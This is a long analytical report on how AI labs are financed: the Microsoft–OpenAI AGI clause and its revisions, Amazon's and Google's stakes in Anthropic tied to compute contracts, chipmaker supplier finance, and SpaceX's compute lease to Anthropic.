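This test would have changed what the clause protected, because the nonprofit could have excluded Microsoft only from a system capable of paying Microsoft and the other early investors in full. A system could be very dangerous well before that point, or could outperform most workers while its owner still lost money, as OpenAI did in 2025. Applying the test would also have required a forecast, because a system might be able to generate $100 billion before it had earned anything. The threshold may also have risen over time if investors' maximum entitlement grew by 20% a year, as Smith's footnote suggests Microsoft's did. That possible rise is an inference from two separate documents, and the 2023 definition itself rests on press reports.

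### Microsoft's veto and the 2025 agreement

OpenAI decided in late 2024 to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation. A financing round led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion, so OpenAI could not get the money unless Microsoft agreed.

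In June 2025 The Decoder relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted OpenAI to remove the AGI clause. OpenAI could also threaten Microsoft. According to a Wall Street Journal report that OODA Loop summarised, Altman and other executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach it. Futurism reported that OpenAI was also considering an antitrust suit.

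This looks much like what economists call a hold-up, because OpenAI had committed itself to a structure it could not change without Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft reportedly asked for a concession in return. A Microsoft executive confirmed the veto in a deposition, but the link between the veto and the clause rests on anonymous sources. Microsoft also had other reasons to bargain hard. Its share of the new company depended on OpenAI's valuation, which Microsoft's adviser, Morgan Stanley, put at $122 billion to $177 billion and OpenAI's adviser, Goldman Sachs, put at $353 billion.

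The agreement of 28 October 2025 gave Microsoft about 27% of the new company, then worth about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). It also removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity. Six days later OpenAI signed a seven-year cloud contract with Amazon.

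The companies kept an AGI clause but rewrote it. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. If the panel did so, the revenue share would end, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other companies' software use the models. But Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI did not explain what these guardrails would be or who would judge whether they were appropriate.

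Under separate terms, Microsoft would keep access to the confidential research methods behind OpenAI's models until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The same terms covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use or research. Apart from those models, they did not cover model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architecture, or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. Verification could therefore stop Microsoft from learning how OpenAI had built its latest system, but Microsoft could still use the models that OpenAI released.

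Microsoft could now also pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to computing-power thresholds that the companies set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

The panel was an improvement in one respect, because neither company could decide alone that OpenAI had reached AGI. But as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out, the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. The announced terms also described no way for the panel to act before OpenAI declared AGI, so the experts would have had nothing to verify if OpenAI made no declaration. Removing the profit caps left it unclear whether the reported $100 billion test, which was based on them, still applied.

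### Two changes in 2026

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest in it, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They said Azure remained the exclusive host of "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests, even for sales that came through Amazon. Microsoft would continue to receive a share of OpenAI's revenue from deals with other clouds. The definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it also stayed the same, although the companies still did not publish the definition.

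Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI changed nearly all of this. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, though they normally launch first on Azure. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a revenue share through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

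With that phrase, the payments no longer depend on AGI. The announcement does not mention the expert panel or the research methods, so it is unclear whether an AGI declaration could still end Microsoft's access to those methods before 2030.

| Version | Money | Exclusivity | Microsoft's licence | Revenue share from OpenAI | Treatment of AGI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for a second | Azure has exclusive cloud rights | Commercial, for pre-AGI technology | Terms not public | The nonprofit board decides; the licence excludes AGI | GeekWire; Willison; Siegler |
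| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | No known change | Exclusive for GPT-3 since 2020 | Terms not public | No known change | GeekWire |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Azure is still the only cloud supplier | Terms not public | Terms not public | Reported test of about $100 billion in profits | GeekWire; Willison |
| 28 October 2025 | $250 billion of Azure purchases; stake of about 27% | No right of first refusal; API exclusive to Azure until AGI | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032; research methods until AGI or 2030 | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | A panel verifies OpenAI's declaration | OpenAI |
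| 27 February 2026 (joint statement) | No change for Microsoft | Stateless APIs exclusive to Azure | No change | Covers sales through other clouds | No change | OpenAI |
| 27 April 2026 | No new investment by Microsoft | None, but products normally launch first on Azure | Non-exclusive; models and products through 2032 | Same rate through 2030, with a cap | No effect on payments | OpenAI |

### What a declaration was worth

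Neither company has announced the percentage of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft. Quartz (2026) reports that it is 20%, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. At that rate, OpenAI would owe $10 billion a year on annual revenue of $50 billion. Under the October 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI at the start of 2028 would have ended the revenue share, saving OpenAI $30 billion on its sales from 2028 to 2030 at that level of revenue. OpenAI might still have owed instalments for earlier years, because the agreement spread the payments over a longer period.

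Under the April 2026 terms, declaring AGI does not reduce OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. A cap, which The Information reported to be $38 billion, now limits the total. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, which would take a little under four years at $50 billion a year.

OpenAI may expect to reach the cap much sooner. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Added to the $38 billion it would still pay, that makes $135 billion in payments without a cap, which at a 20% share implies revenue of about $675 billion over the period. If sales grow that fast, the cap is worth several times as much to OpenAI as the AGI declaration in the example.

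### Was it a safety device?

The financial terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration would have ended its payments and let it sell through other clouds. Microsoft had an equally strong reason to deny that any system qualified as AGI. An OpenAI board that cared only about safety might have made the same declaration for better reasons, but outsiders could not have told which motive was behind it.

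OpenAI also had reasons not to use the clause. For most of the time it was in force, a declaration of AGI by the board would have excluded the company that supplied nearly all of OpenAI's computing power. Microsoft could have contested the decision in court or offered less new capacity, and later investors might have wondered whether the board would exclude them too. The reported profit test would have made a declaration even harder, at least until OpenAI's systems could earn vast sums. OpenAI never announced that it had invoked the clause.

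The clause's vagueness made things worse. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Nadella was also dismissive, as The Decoder noted, yet two months later their companies made large payments depend on it. Others could also exploit the uncertainty, as Musk's lawsuit did when it used the clause to argue that, if OpenAI had already achieved AGI, at least part of Microsoft's licence was void. A jury would then have had to answer a question on which the two companies' chief executives disagreed.

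The companies could also bargain over the AGI clause. It existed to protect people outside both firms, but OpenAI could give up parts of it in return for Microsoft's approval of the new structure. That approval helped OpenAI raise money, which may have benefited its mission. Even so, a safeguard is weaker if managers can trade it away for commercial terms.

Still, the clause arguably protected OpenAI's mission. It left the decision about the most powerful systems to a nonprofit board rather than to an investor that wanted to sell them. Microsoft reportedly took the possibility of a declaration seriously enough to hold up a restructuring that was worth tens of billions of dollars to Microsoft itself. Even unused, the clause probably helped OpenAI win the freedom to buy computing elsewhere. OpenAI might also have used it to withhold a dangerous model from a partner eager to release it. After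 October 2025, Microsoft would have had a right to such a model as long as the licence covered it and the unspecified guardrails were in place.

The case for removing the clause is that billions of dollars should not depend on a judgement about what an AI system can do. OpenAI's researchers can now say whether a model is AGI without starting a dispute about revenue. The revenue share no longer gives Microsoft a financial reason to play down what OpenAI's models can do. The change also removes a temptation to choose tests of a model's abilities for the results they would give.

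On balance, the April 2026 change did little harm, because the October 2025 agreement had already given Microsoft rights to models developed after AGI, which was the more important loss for safety. The remaining dispute was mainly about payments, exclusivity and research methods. The companies could have fixed the payments, as they eventually did, and still kept a power for the nonprofit to withhold a particular model on safety grounds, without anyone having to decide whether the model was AGI.

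### Who depends on whom now

OpenAI told prospective investors in early 2026 that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". It warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*, which draws on CNBC's account of the investor document. An OpenAI spokesperson called the warning standard legal language that had been in place for years. The warning confirms how much OpenAI relied on one partner, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft had threatened anything, because companies list even remote risks in such documents.

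The figures for what Microsoft received are more reliable, because they come from an audited annual report. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. That was about 7% of its total revenue of $331.8 billion. OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of the year. By then Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised to invest, so that year's revenue from OpenAI was about twice its total investment to date. Microsoft also has to pay to build and run the data centres that generate this revenue, so its profit is smaller. Its stake in OpenAI had fallen to about 25% as OpenAI sold shares to others.

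Microsoft depends on OpenAI more for its future cloud business than for its present income. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), by a journalist who has long covered Microsoft, reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of the company's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%.

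Microsoft could survive losing 7% of its revenue much more easily than OpenAI could replace its largest supplier at short notice. But if OpenAI failed to pay for the capacity it has ordered, Microsoft would have to find other customers for an enormous amount of computing power. Both companies have begun to spread the risk. OpenAI now also buys from Amazon and Google, and Microsoft sells Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thinks this suits Microsoft better, because it can offer customers whichever models are best, while OpenAI has to keep producing the best ones to attract cloud providers.

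## How are Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic tied to computing contracts?

OpenAI relied on one backer for years, but Anthropic took money from two competing cloud companies, Amazon and Google. This section's account of the 2026 deal terms is based mostly on reports by journalists and newsletters about Anthropic's prospectus and the contracts published with it. The earlier history is based on press accounts.

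### The first investments

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023. It put in $1.25 billion of a planned $4 billion, according to *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026) by 财联社, a Chinese financial news service. In return, Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS) the primary cloud provider for its key workloads and offered its Claude models to AWS customers. By 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion, all through convertible notes.

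The notes let Amazon buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year of the note, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Investors in the public offering paid $83 a share.

Google's financing also began with agreements in 2023 and 2024, and its notes later became shares. Google's stake is roughly 14%, with a contractual limit of 15%, according to court documents cited in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). By the eve of the public offering, Google had invested about $23 billion and Amazon $18 billion, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Less is known about the cloud purchases that accompanied Google's early investments.

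### The April 2026 deals

In early 2026, Anthropic ran short of computing power. Demand for its coding tool, Claude Code, and a second product, Cowork, surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Anthropic raised prices for its heaviest business users, and some consumers complained of worse service.

Amazon agreed in April to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity to train and run its models (Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*). The prospectus later put the binding minimum at $110.0 billion, payable by April 2036.

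That minimum would not pay for five gigawatts over the whole period. It averages $11 billion a year, which covers about 1.3 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 billion a year to own and run a gigawatt. Amazon's own chips may cost less than the hardware in that estimate, but probably not by enough to make up the difference. The five gigawatts is therefore better read as a maximum that Anthropic may eventually use, at a total cost well above $110 billion.

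Days later, Google announced that it would invest $10 billion in cash at a $350 billion valuation and up to $30 billion more, and that Anthropic would get five gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet*. The deal expanded an existing arrangement with the chipmaker Broadcom, which helps supply Google's AI chips, known as TPUs. Anthropic must spend a minimum of about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033.

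Amazon and Google bought the same class of non-voting preferred stock in Anthropic at a $350 billion valuation, and within about two months other investors were paying more than double the price. Anthropic may have accepted a low price because it needed computing capacity. But the valuation was close to the one from its February funding round, so the two companies may simply have bought shortly before the price rose.

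### What releases the later money

Amazon and Google owe Anthropic the rest of the money only if certain conditions are met. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes these conditions from the prospectus. Amazon's money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon. Anthropic can request Google's money until December 2030, subject to conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and to targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding tied to it. Anthropic told investors that it had exceeded the targets in the past.

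Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out parts of the published contracts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. Outsiders therefore know what kind of milestone applies but cannot tell how close Anthropic is to missing one. US securities rules let a company withhold contract terms that it treats as confidential and considers not material.

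By October, Amazon had $15 billion of its planned later investment left to make, and Google had $20 billion. Amazon's amount was down from the $20 billion announced in April because it had bought another $5 billion of preferred stock. Google may likewise have bought $10 billion of shares out of its planned $30 billion, but public accounts neither confirm this nor rule it out.

| Term | Amazon | Google | Source |
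| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid under the spring 2026 deal | $5 billion | $10 billion | Zinner |
| Later funding, as announced | Up to $20 billion | Up to $30 billion | Axios; Axios |
| Computing capacity, as announced | Up to 5 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts | Axios; Axios |
| Main conditions for later funding | Capacity milestones | Revenue targets; terms of third-party compute agreements | Zinner |
| Later funding available in October 2026 | $15 billion | $20 billion | Zinner |
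| Limit on ownership, which the investor can waive | 12% | 14.99% | Zinner |
| Reported stake after the offering | 14.6% | 13.4% | Lichtenberg |

Amazon's milestones encourage Anthropic to take up Amazon's capacity on schedule, even if another supplier offers better terms. Google's reward growth, so they could in principle discourage a long safety delay. The twelve-month window weakens this effect. If Anthropic had earned $60 billion over the previous year and a delayed release cost it $1 billion, the total would fall by less than 2%. A delay would probably matter only if it were long or came when Anthropic was near a target. None of the disclosed conditions concerns release dates or safety tests, though the redacted text might.

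Anthropic also needs the money less than it did. The November share sales, which it expected to raise about $117 billion after fees, left it with roughly ten times the conditional funding that remained from Amazon and Google. A threat to defer some of that funding would be a minor problem at most.

### Google's purchase at the public offering

Google bought another $10 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering, at the public price of $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this was partly an early payment of money already promised, because the purchase reduced Google's remaining conditional funding from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic therefore gained less new financing than the announcement might suggest. But it received the $10 billion at once, and Google can no longer defer that part if revenue falls short.

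After these sales, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%, all in stock without a general vote. The banks that managed the offering then exercised their option to buy extra shares, which lowered those stakes to about 14.5% and 13.3%.

### How Amazon can own more than its cap

Amazon's agreement caps its ownership of Anthropic at 12%, which limits how many of its notes can convert into shares. Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the offering. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the offering, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and notes for another 1.55 billion shares remained as debt. Those notes can convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the cap.

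The 12% cap and Amazon's reported 14.6% stake almost certainly use different share counts. Anthropic had 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering, and 12% of that is 1.59 billion. Amazon already had more than 1.6 billion shares before it converted any notes at the offering, so the cap would have blocked any conversion if it used that count. Amazon ended up with 1.94 billion shares, which is 12% of about 16.1 billion. The prospectus also lists shares that Anthropic may issue later, such as those promised to staff, which bring the total to 18.1 billion. The cap most likely counts some of these future shares, while the 14.6% figure excludes them.

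The cap gives Anthropic little protection, since Amazon can waive it. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic. It loses little by waiting, because the notes entitle it to a fixed number of shares and gain value as the share price rises. But it clearly has reason to convert before the notes mature, because at maturity Anthropic would owe only the original loan of about $5 billion, while the shares were worth roughly $128 billion at the offering price. Amazon could take that repayment in cash or deduct it from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

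### From investment to cloud revenue

If Amazon pays Anthropic one dollar for new shares, it records no expense, because it has exchanged cash for an asset. Anthropic later spends the dollar on computing from AWS, which records a dollar of revenue when it delivers the service. AWS made $17.77 billion of operating income on $45.98 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026)). At that margin, AWS spends about 61 cents providing the service and keeps 39 cents as profit. Amazon then has its dollar back and still owns the shares, which in effect cost it the 61 cents it spent providing the computing.

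Anthropic's order can affect Amazon's reported figures before Anthropic pays anything. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in signed orders, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on Amazon's earnings call. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of that backlog, but Sean notes that Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity.

AWS's revenue from Anthropic is real, because AWS ran the machines and Anthropic used them. But it is weaker evidence of demand than an ordinary sale, because Amazon helped finance its customer. How much weaker depends on whether Anthropic could have paid from its own sales. It could not in early 2025, when computing cost far more than Anthropic earned, but by the first half of 2026 its customers' payments could cover the bill.

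Other evidence from 2026 suggests that Anthropic was not simply returning its investors' money to them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic had spent little of the $141 billion it had raised. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter, although the cost of short-term compute pushed it back into an operating loss. Even if Anthropic had spent all $10 billion of Amazon's 2026 investment on AWS within a year, that would be only about 5% of AWS's annual sales at the third-quarter rate.

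So Amazon's investment probably explains little of AWS's recent growth. But the longer-term orders are Anthropic's promises to buy computing, and sales in 2026 cannot show that its customers will need that much in 2033 or 2036.

### Gains on paper

Amazon and Google have also reported large gains from the rise in Anthropic's value. Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, its gains on private investments came to $62.9 billion, mostly from Anthropic stock. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on a holding that its filings describe only as "a private company" and that Lichtenberg identifies as Anthropic.

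These gains bring in no cash until the investor sells, and they can obscure how the rest of the business is doing. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's operating income rose by 55%, but Amazon's net income fell slightly, mainly because the same quarter a year earlier had included the $9.5 billion gain.

Amazon also accounts for its Anthropic stock and notes differently. It values the stock at the price from the latest funding round, so a new round can produce a sudden profit. It re-estimates the value of the notes every quarter and keeps those gains out of net income. Anthropic treats the same notes as debt, so it records a loss when its value rises. Mowshowitz attributes most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 to this effect.

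At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' comparison of their filings. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, both companies can start their valuations from a market price.

### The tie to Amazon's chips

Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium, as an alternative to Nvidia's. Anthropic's commitment of more than $100 billion covers Trainium chips, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* specifies that these are the second and third generations. It is unclear how much of the money Anthropic must spend on Trainium rather than on other Amazon services.

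The minimum payment and the milestones for Amazon's later funding strengthen the tie. Anthropic may save nothing by moving work to a cheaper chip elsewhere, because it would still owe the minimum. It would also reach the milestones more slowly if it took up less capacity.

For now Anthropic can use Trainium only through AWS, so its work adapting software to the chip would lose its value if it left Amazon. Amazon could use that dependence to demand better terms. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company intends to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027, which could make the work more portable. Google's chips are already less closely tied to its cloud. Augment describes a roughly $36 billion debt deal in which a separate company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in several states.

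Amazon benefits from a leading lab using its chips. Jassy said customers' commitments to Trainium and to Amazon's general-purpose processor, Graviton, had grown more than twentyfold in a year. Anthropic's order may account for much of that increase. Amazon has a reason to keep Anthropic satisfied, because other buyers might doubt Trainium's quality if Anthropic moved away from it.

### Two rivals and a third cloud

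Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider early on, but by 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend more with Google than with Amazon, and over a shorter period. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) also found more of its announced spending going to SpaceX than to Amazon. This is the best evidence that having several backers has given Anthropic real freedom. Anthropic's shortage of capacity would explain both April deals. Their timing, within days of each other, might suggest a bidding contest, but Anthropic had signed Google's contract in March, before Amazon's.

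*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it manages Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips as "a single, fungible pool". That flexibility helps only if another supplier has spare capacity, and Jassy said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as AWS could install it. Amazon and Google may therefore compete hard for Anthropic's next order, but neither could quickly replace several gigawatts if the other withdrew them.

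Microsoft is a smaller alternative to Amazon and Google. It agreed in late 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and bought $1 billion of stock at the offering. Anthropic has committed to spend less than half as much with Microsoft as with Amazon. Microsoft's main value to Anthropic may be that it can supply computing without Amazon's or Google's chips. It is also a third large sales channel. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, customers could get it from Google or Microsoft, and Amazon would risk losing those customers' other cloud business.

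Amazon's stake in Anthropic also makes any threat by Amazon to restrict Anthropic's computing supply less believable. Amazon's Anthropic shares and unconverted notes were worth about $289 billion at the offering price. If a public dispute lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, Amazon would lose about $14 billion on paper, more than Anthropic's minimum payments for a year. Google's Anthropic shares, worth about $147 billion, give it a similar reason for restraint.

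Amazon and Google can still favour others in less visible ways. Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might put its needs behind their own or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon, for example, has also invested in OpenAI. The rivalry between Amazon and Google would also give Anthropic little protection if both objected to a long pause in releases. They might both object because they own Anthropic shares, which gain value from faster growth.

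## How do chipmakers, rival developers and other suppliers finance the labs that buy from them?

Supplier finance is money a seller provides so that a customer can buy its goods, as when a carmaker lends a driver the money to buy a car. Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic are partly supplier finance, and chipmakers have made similar deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The deals differ in who receives shares and in what the supplier can still withhold after signing.

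### Broadcom takes notes instead of rent

Broadcom turns Google's TPU designs into working chips. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of that, about a third, in convertible notes, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

The notes are expensive. Rijo found that they carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. If it issued $10 billion of notes and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $15.6 billion at 9% and $19.0 billion at 13%.

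Broadcom could withhold both chips and credit from Anthropic. In April 2026, it disclosed that Anthropic's access to about 3.5 gigawatts of new capacity from 2027 depends on the lab's continued commercial performance, Particle News reported. Anthropic also warned investors that certain defaults could make much of its rent due at once and limit its use of the notes to pay that rent, so it could lose the credit when it most needed it. Anthropic has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

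This financing would matter in a safety delay only if the delay cut Anthropic's revenue severely. About $70.7 billion of the lab's commitments to all suppliers fall due in the year from the end of September 2026, according to Zinner, and its November share sales alone raised more than that. Anthropic can probably pay its rent in cash and keep the notes as insurance.

Broadcom also depends on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that a year of Anthropic's commitments equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue. Tom's Hardware describes Broadcom's separate chip programme with OpenAI as a ten-gigawatt effort, but it involves different chips, so OpenAI could not simply take over Anthropic's order.

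Broadcom is also raising outside money to finance computing capacity for Anthropic. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reported talks with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone in August. In October, Blackstone and three banks announced a $63 billion transaction with Broadcom to support capacity for Anthropic, according to *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (AiSeek, 2026). More firms now have a reason to care whether Anthropic keeps growing, including some that have never had it as a customer.

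### AMD and Nvidia exchange shares for chip orders

Under a July 2026 deal, Anthropic will buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's MI450 chips and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AMD Says Will Invest up to $5 Bn in Anthropic* (2026). AMD's money becomes available as its chips reach delivery and deployment milestones. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt, which would make the full order worth around $60 billion. The full investment therefore resembles a discount of about 8%, except that AMD receives stock in return.

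AMD could withhold an instalment if the chips were not running on schedule. But AMD is partly responsible for delivery, so its own delays might also postpone its payments to Anthropic. AMD paid $2.5 billion early, at Anthropic's public offering, all of which counts toward its commitment. Only the remaining $2.5 billion depends on milestones.

AMD's deal with OpenAI lets the lab acquire shares in its supplier, rather than the other way around. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in steps as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD chips, which gives it a strong reason to keep buying them. The last step also requires AMD's share price to reach $600, which would make the full package worth $96 billion. OpenAI could end up owning close to a tenth of AMD, which might give it some influence over the chipmaker.

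In September 2025 Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems came into use. The stages would have given Nvidia repeated chances to withhold money. The companies never completed that plan, and in February 2026 they announced the $30 billion investment instead. Nvidia had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised at the same time to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips.

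Nvidia's more lasting advantage is probably its control over who gets new chips first. That gives it more influence over OpenAI than over Anthropic, which also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips and rents Nvidia's from other companies. To limit Anthropic's access to its chips, Nvidia would have to hold back chips from customers such as Microsoft.

### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI, and Oracle's borrowing

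Amazon split its investment in OpenAI into an initial $15 billion and another $35 billion to follow when "certain conditions" are met. The companies' February 2026 announcement did not name the conditions, but The Information reported that the second payment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July and held a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI was still private and had not declared AGI, so either Amazon waived or changed those conditions, or OpenAI could satisfy them another way. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models between the two dates, which made the partnership more valuable to Amazon, but that sequence doesn't show that Amazon asked for the change.

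For about five months, Amazon could withhold $35 billion from OpenAI. It can no longer do so, and its remaining influence comes from supplying OpenAI with cloud computing. In the same deal, OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

Oracle helps finance OpenAI, although it has not announced any investment in the company. It borrows to equip data centres and recovers the money as OpenAI pays for the capacity, so OpenAI doesn't have to raise that money itself. In February 2026, Oracle said it planned to raise $45–50 billion during the year through debt and new shares. Oracle could put pressure on OpenAI by delivering a site late or giving another customer priority. But it needs OpenAI's payments to service its debts, so a long dispute could hurt Oracle at least as much as OpenAI.

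### Seven suppliers buy stock without votes

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it also sold 313 million Class N shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Anthropic announced that they paid the public price of $83 a share, about $26.0 billion in all.

Google, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft account for about $14.5 billion of that, leaving about $11.5 billion for the other three. Nvidia had been in talks to invest up to $10 billion, according to a September report linked from 龙's *报道：博通同意向Anthropic提供最高420亿美元贷款*, so it was probably the largest buyer of the three.

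These purchases gave the suppliers very little new power. The shares carry no general vote, and Anthropic already has the cash, so no buyer can withhold it over a missed target. Zinner points out that the suppliers' separate contracts give them rights that their shares do not, including rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if rent goes unpaid. He adds that having these rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

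### Renting from a rival

SpaceX built the Colossus 1 data centre for Grok, xAI's chatbot, but had trouble using it. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Grok also had too few paying users to use the site's full capacity. An analyst quoted in Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026) put Grok's annual revenue below $1 billion, when Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion.

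The lease began in May 2026 and grew quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in SpaceX's June prospectus with those in Anthropic's October filing.

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | During 2029 |
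| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027, for two agreements |
| Earliest exit after 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

The often-quoted rent of $1.25 billion a month is therefore out of date, and both companies must now wait longer before they can leave. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) stresses that the $120.5 billion is a maximum rather than a fixed commitment.

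SpaceX asked for the short notice period. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said he "thought we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. SpaceX's lawyers also cited the exit clause when the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked why the company had not published the contracts. They replied that SpaceX did not substantially depend on the contracts, because either side could leave and other customers would readily take the capacity.

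If the lawyers were right, SpaceX would lose little by ending the lease, and a threat to do so would be believable. That case was easier to make in June than in October. One customer, which SpaceX calls only Customer B and Bloomberg reported is Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.0 billion. By November, rent from Anthropic and Google made up more than half of SpaceX's income (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). SpaceX could perhaps find new tenants during a shortage, but replacing $3.1 billion a month at once would be difficult.

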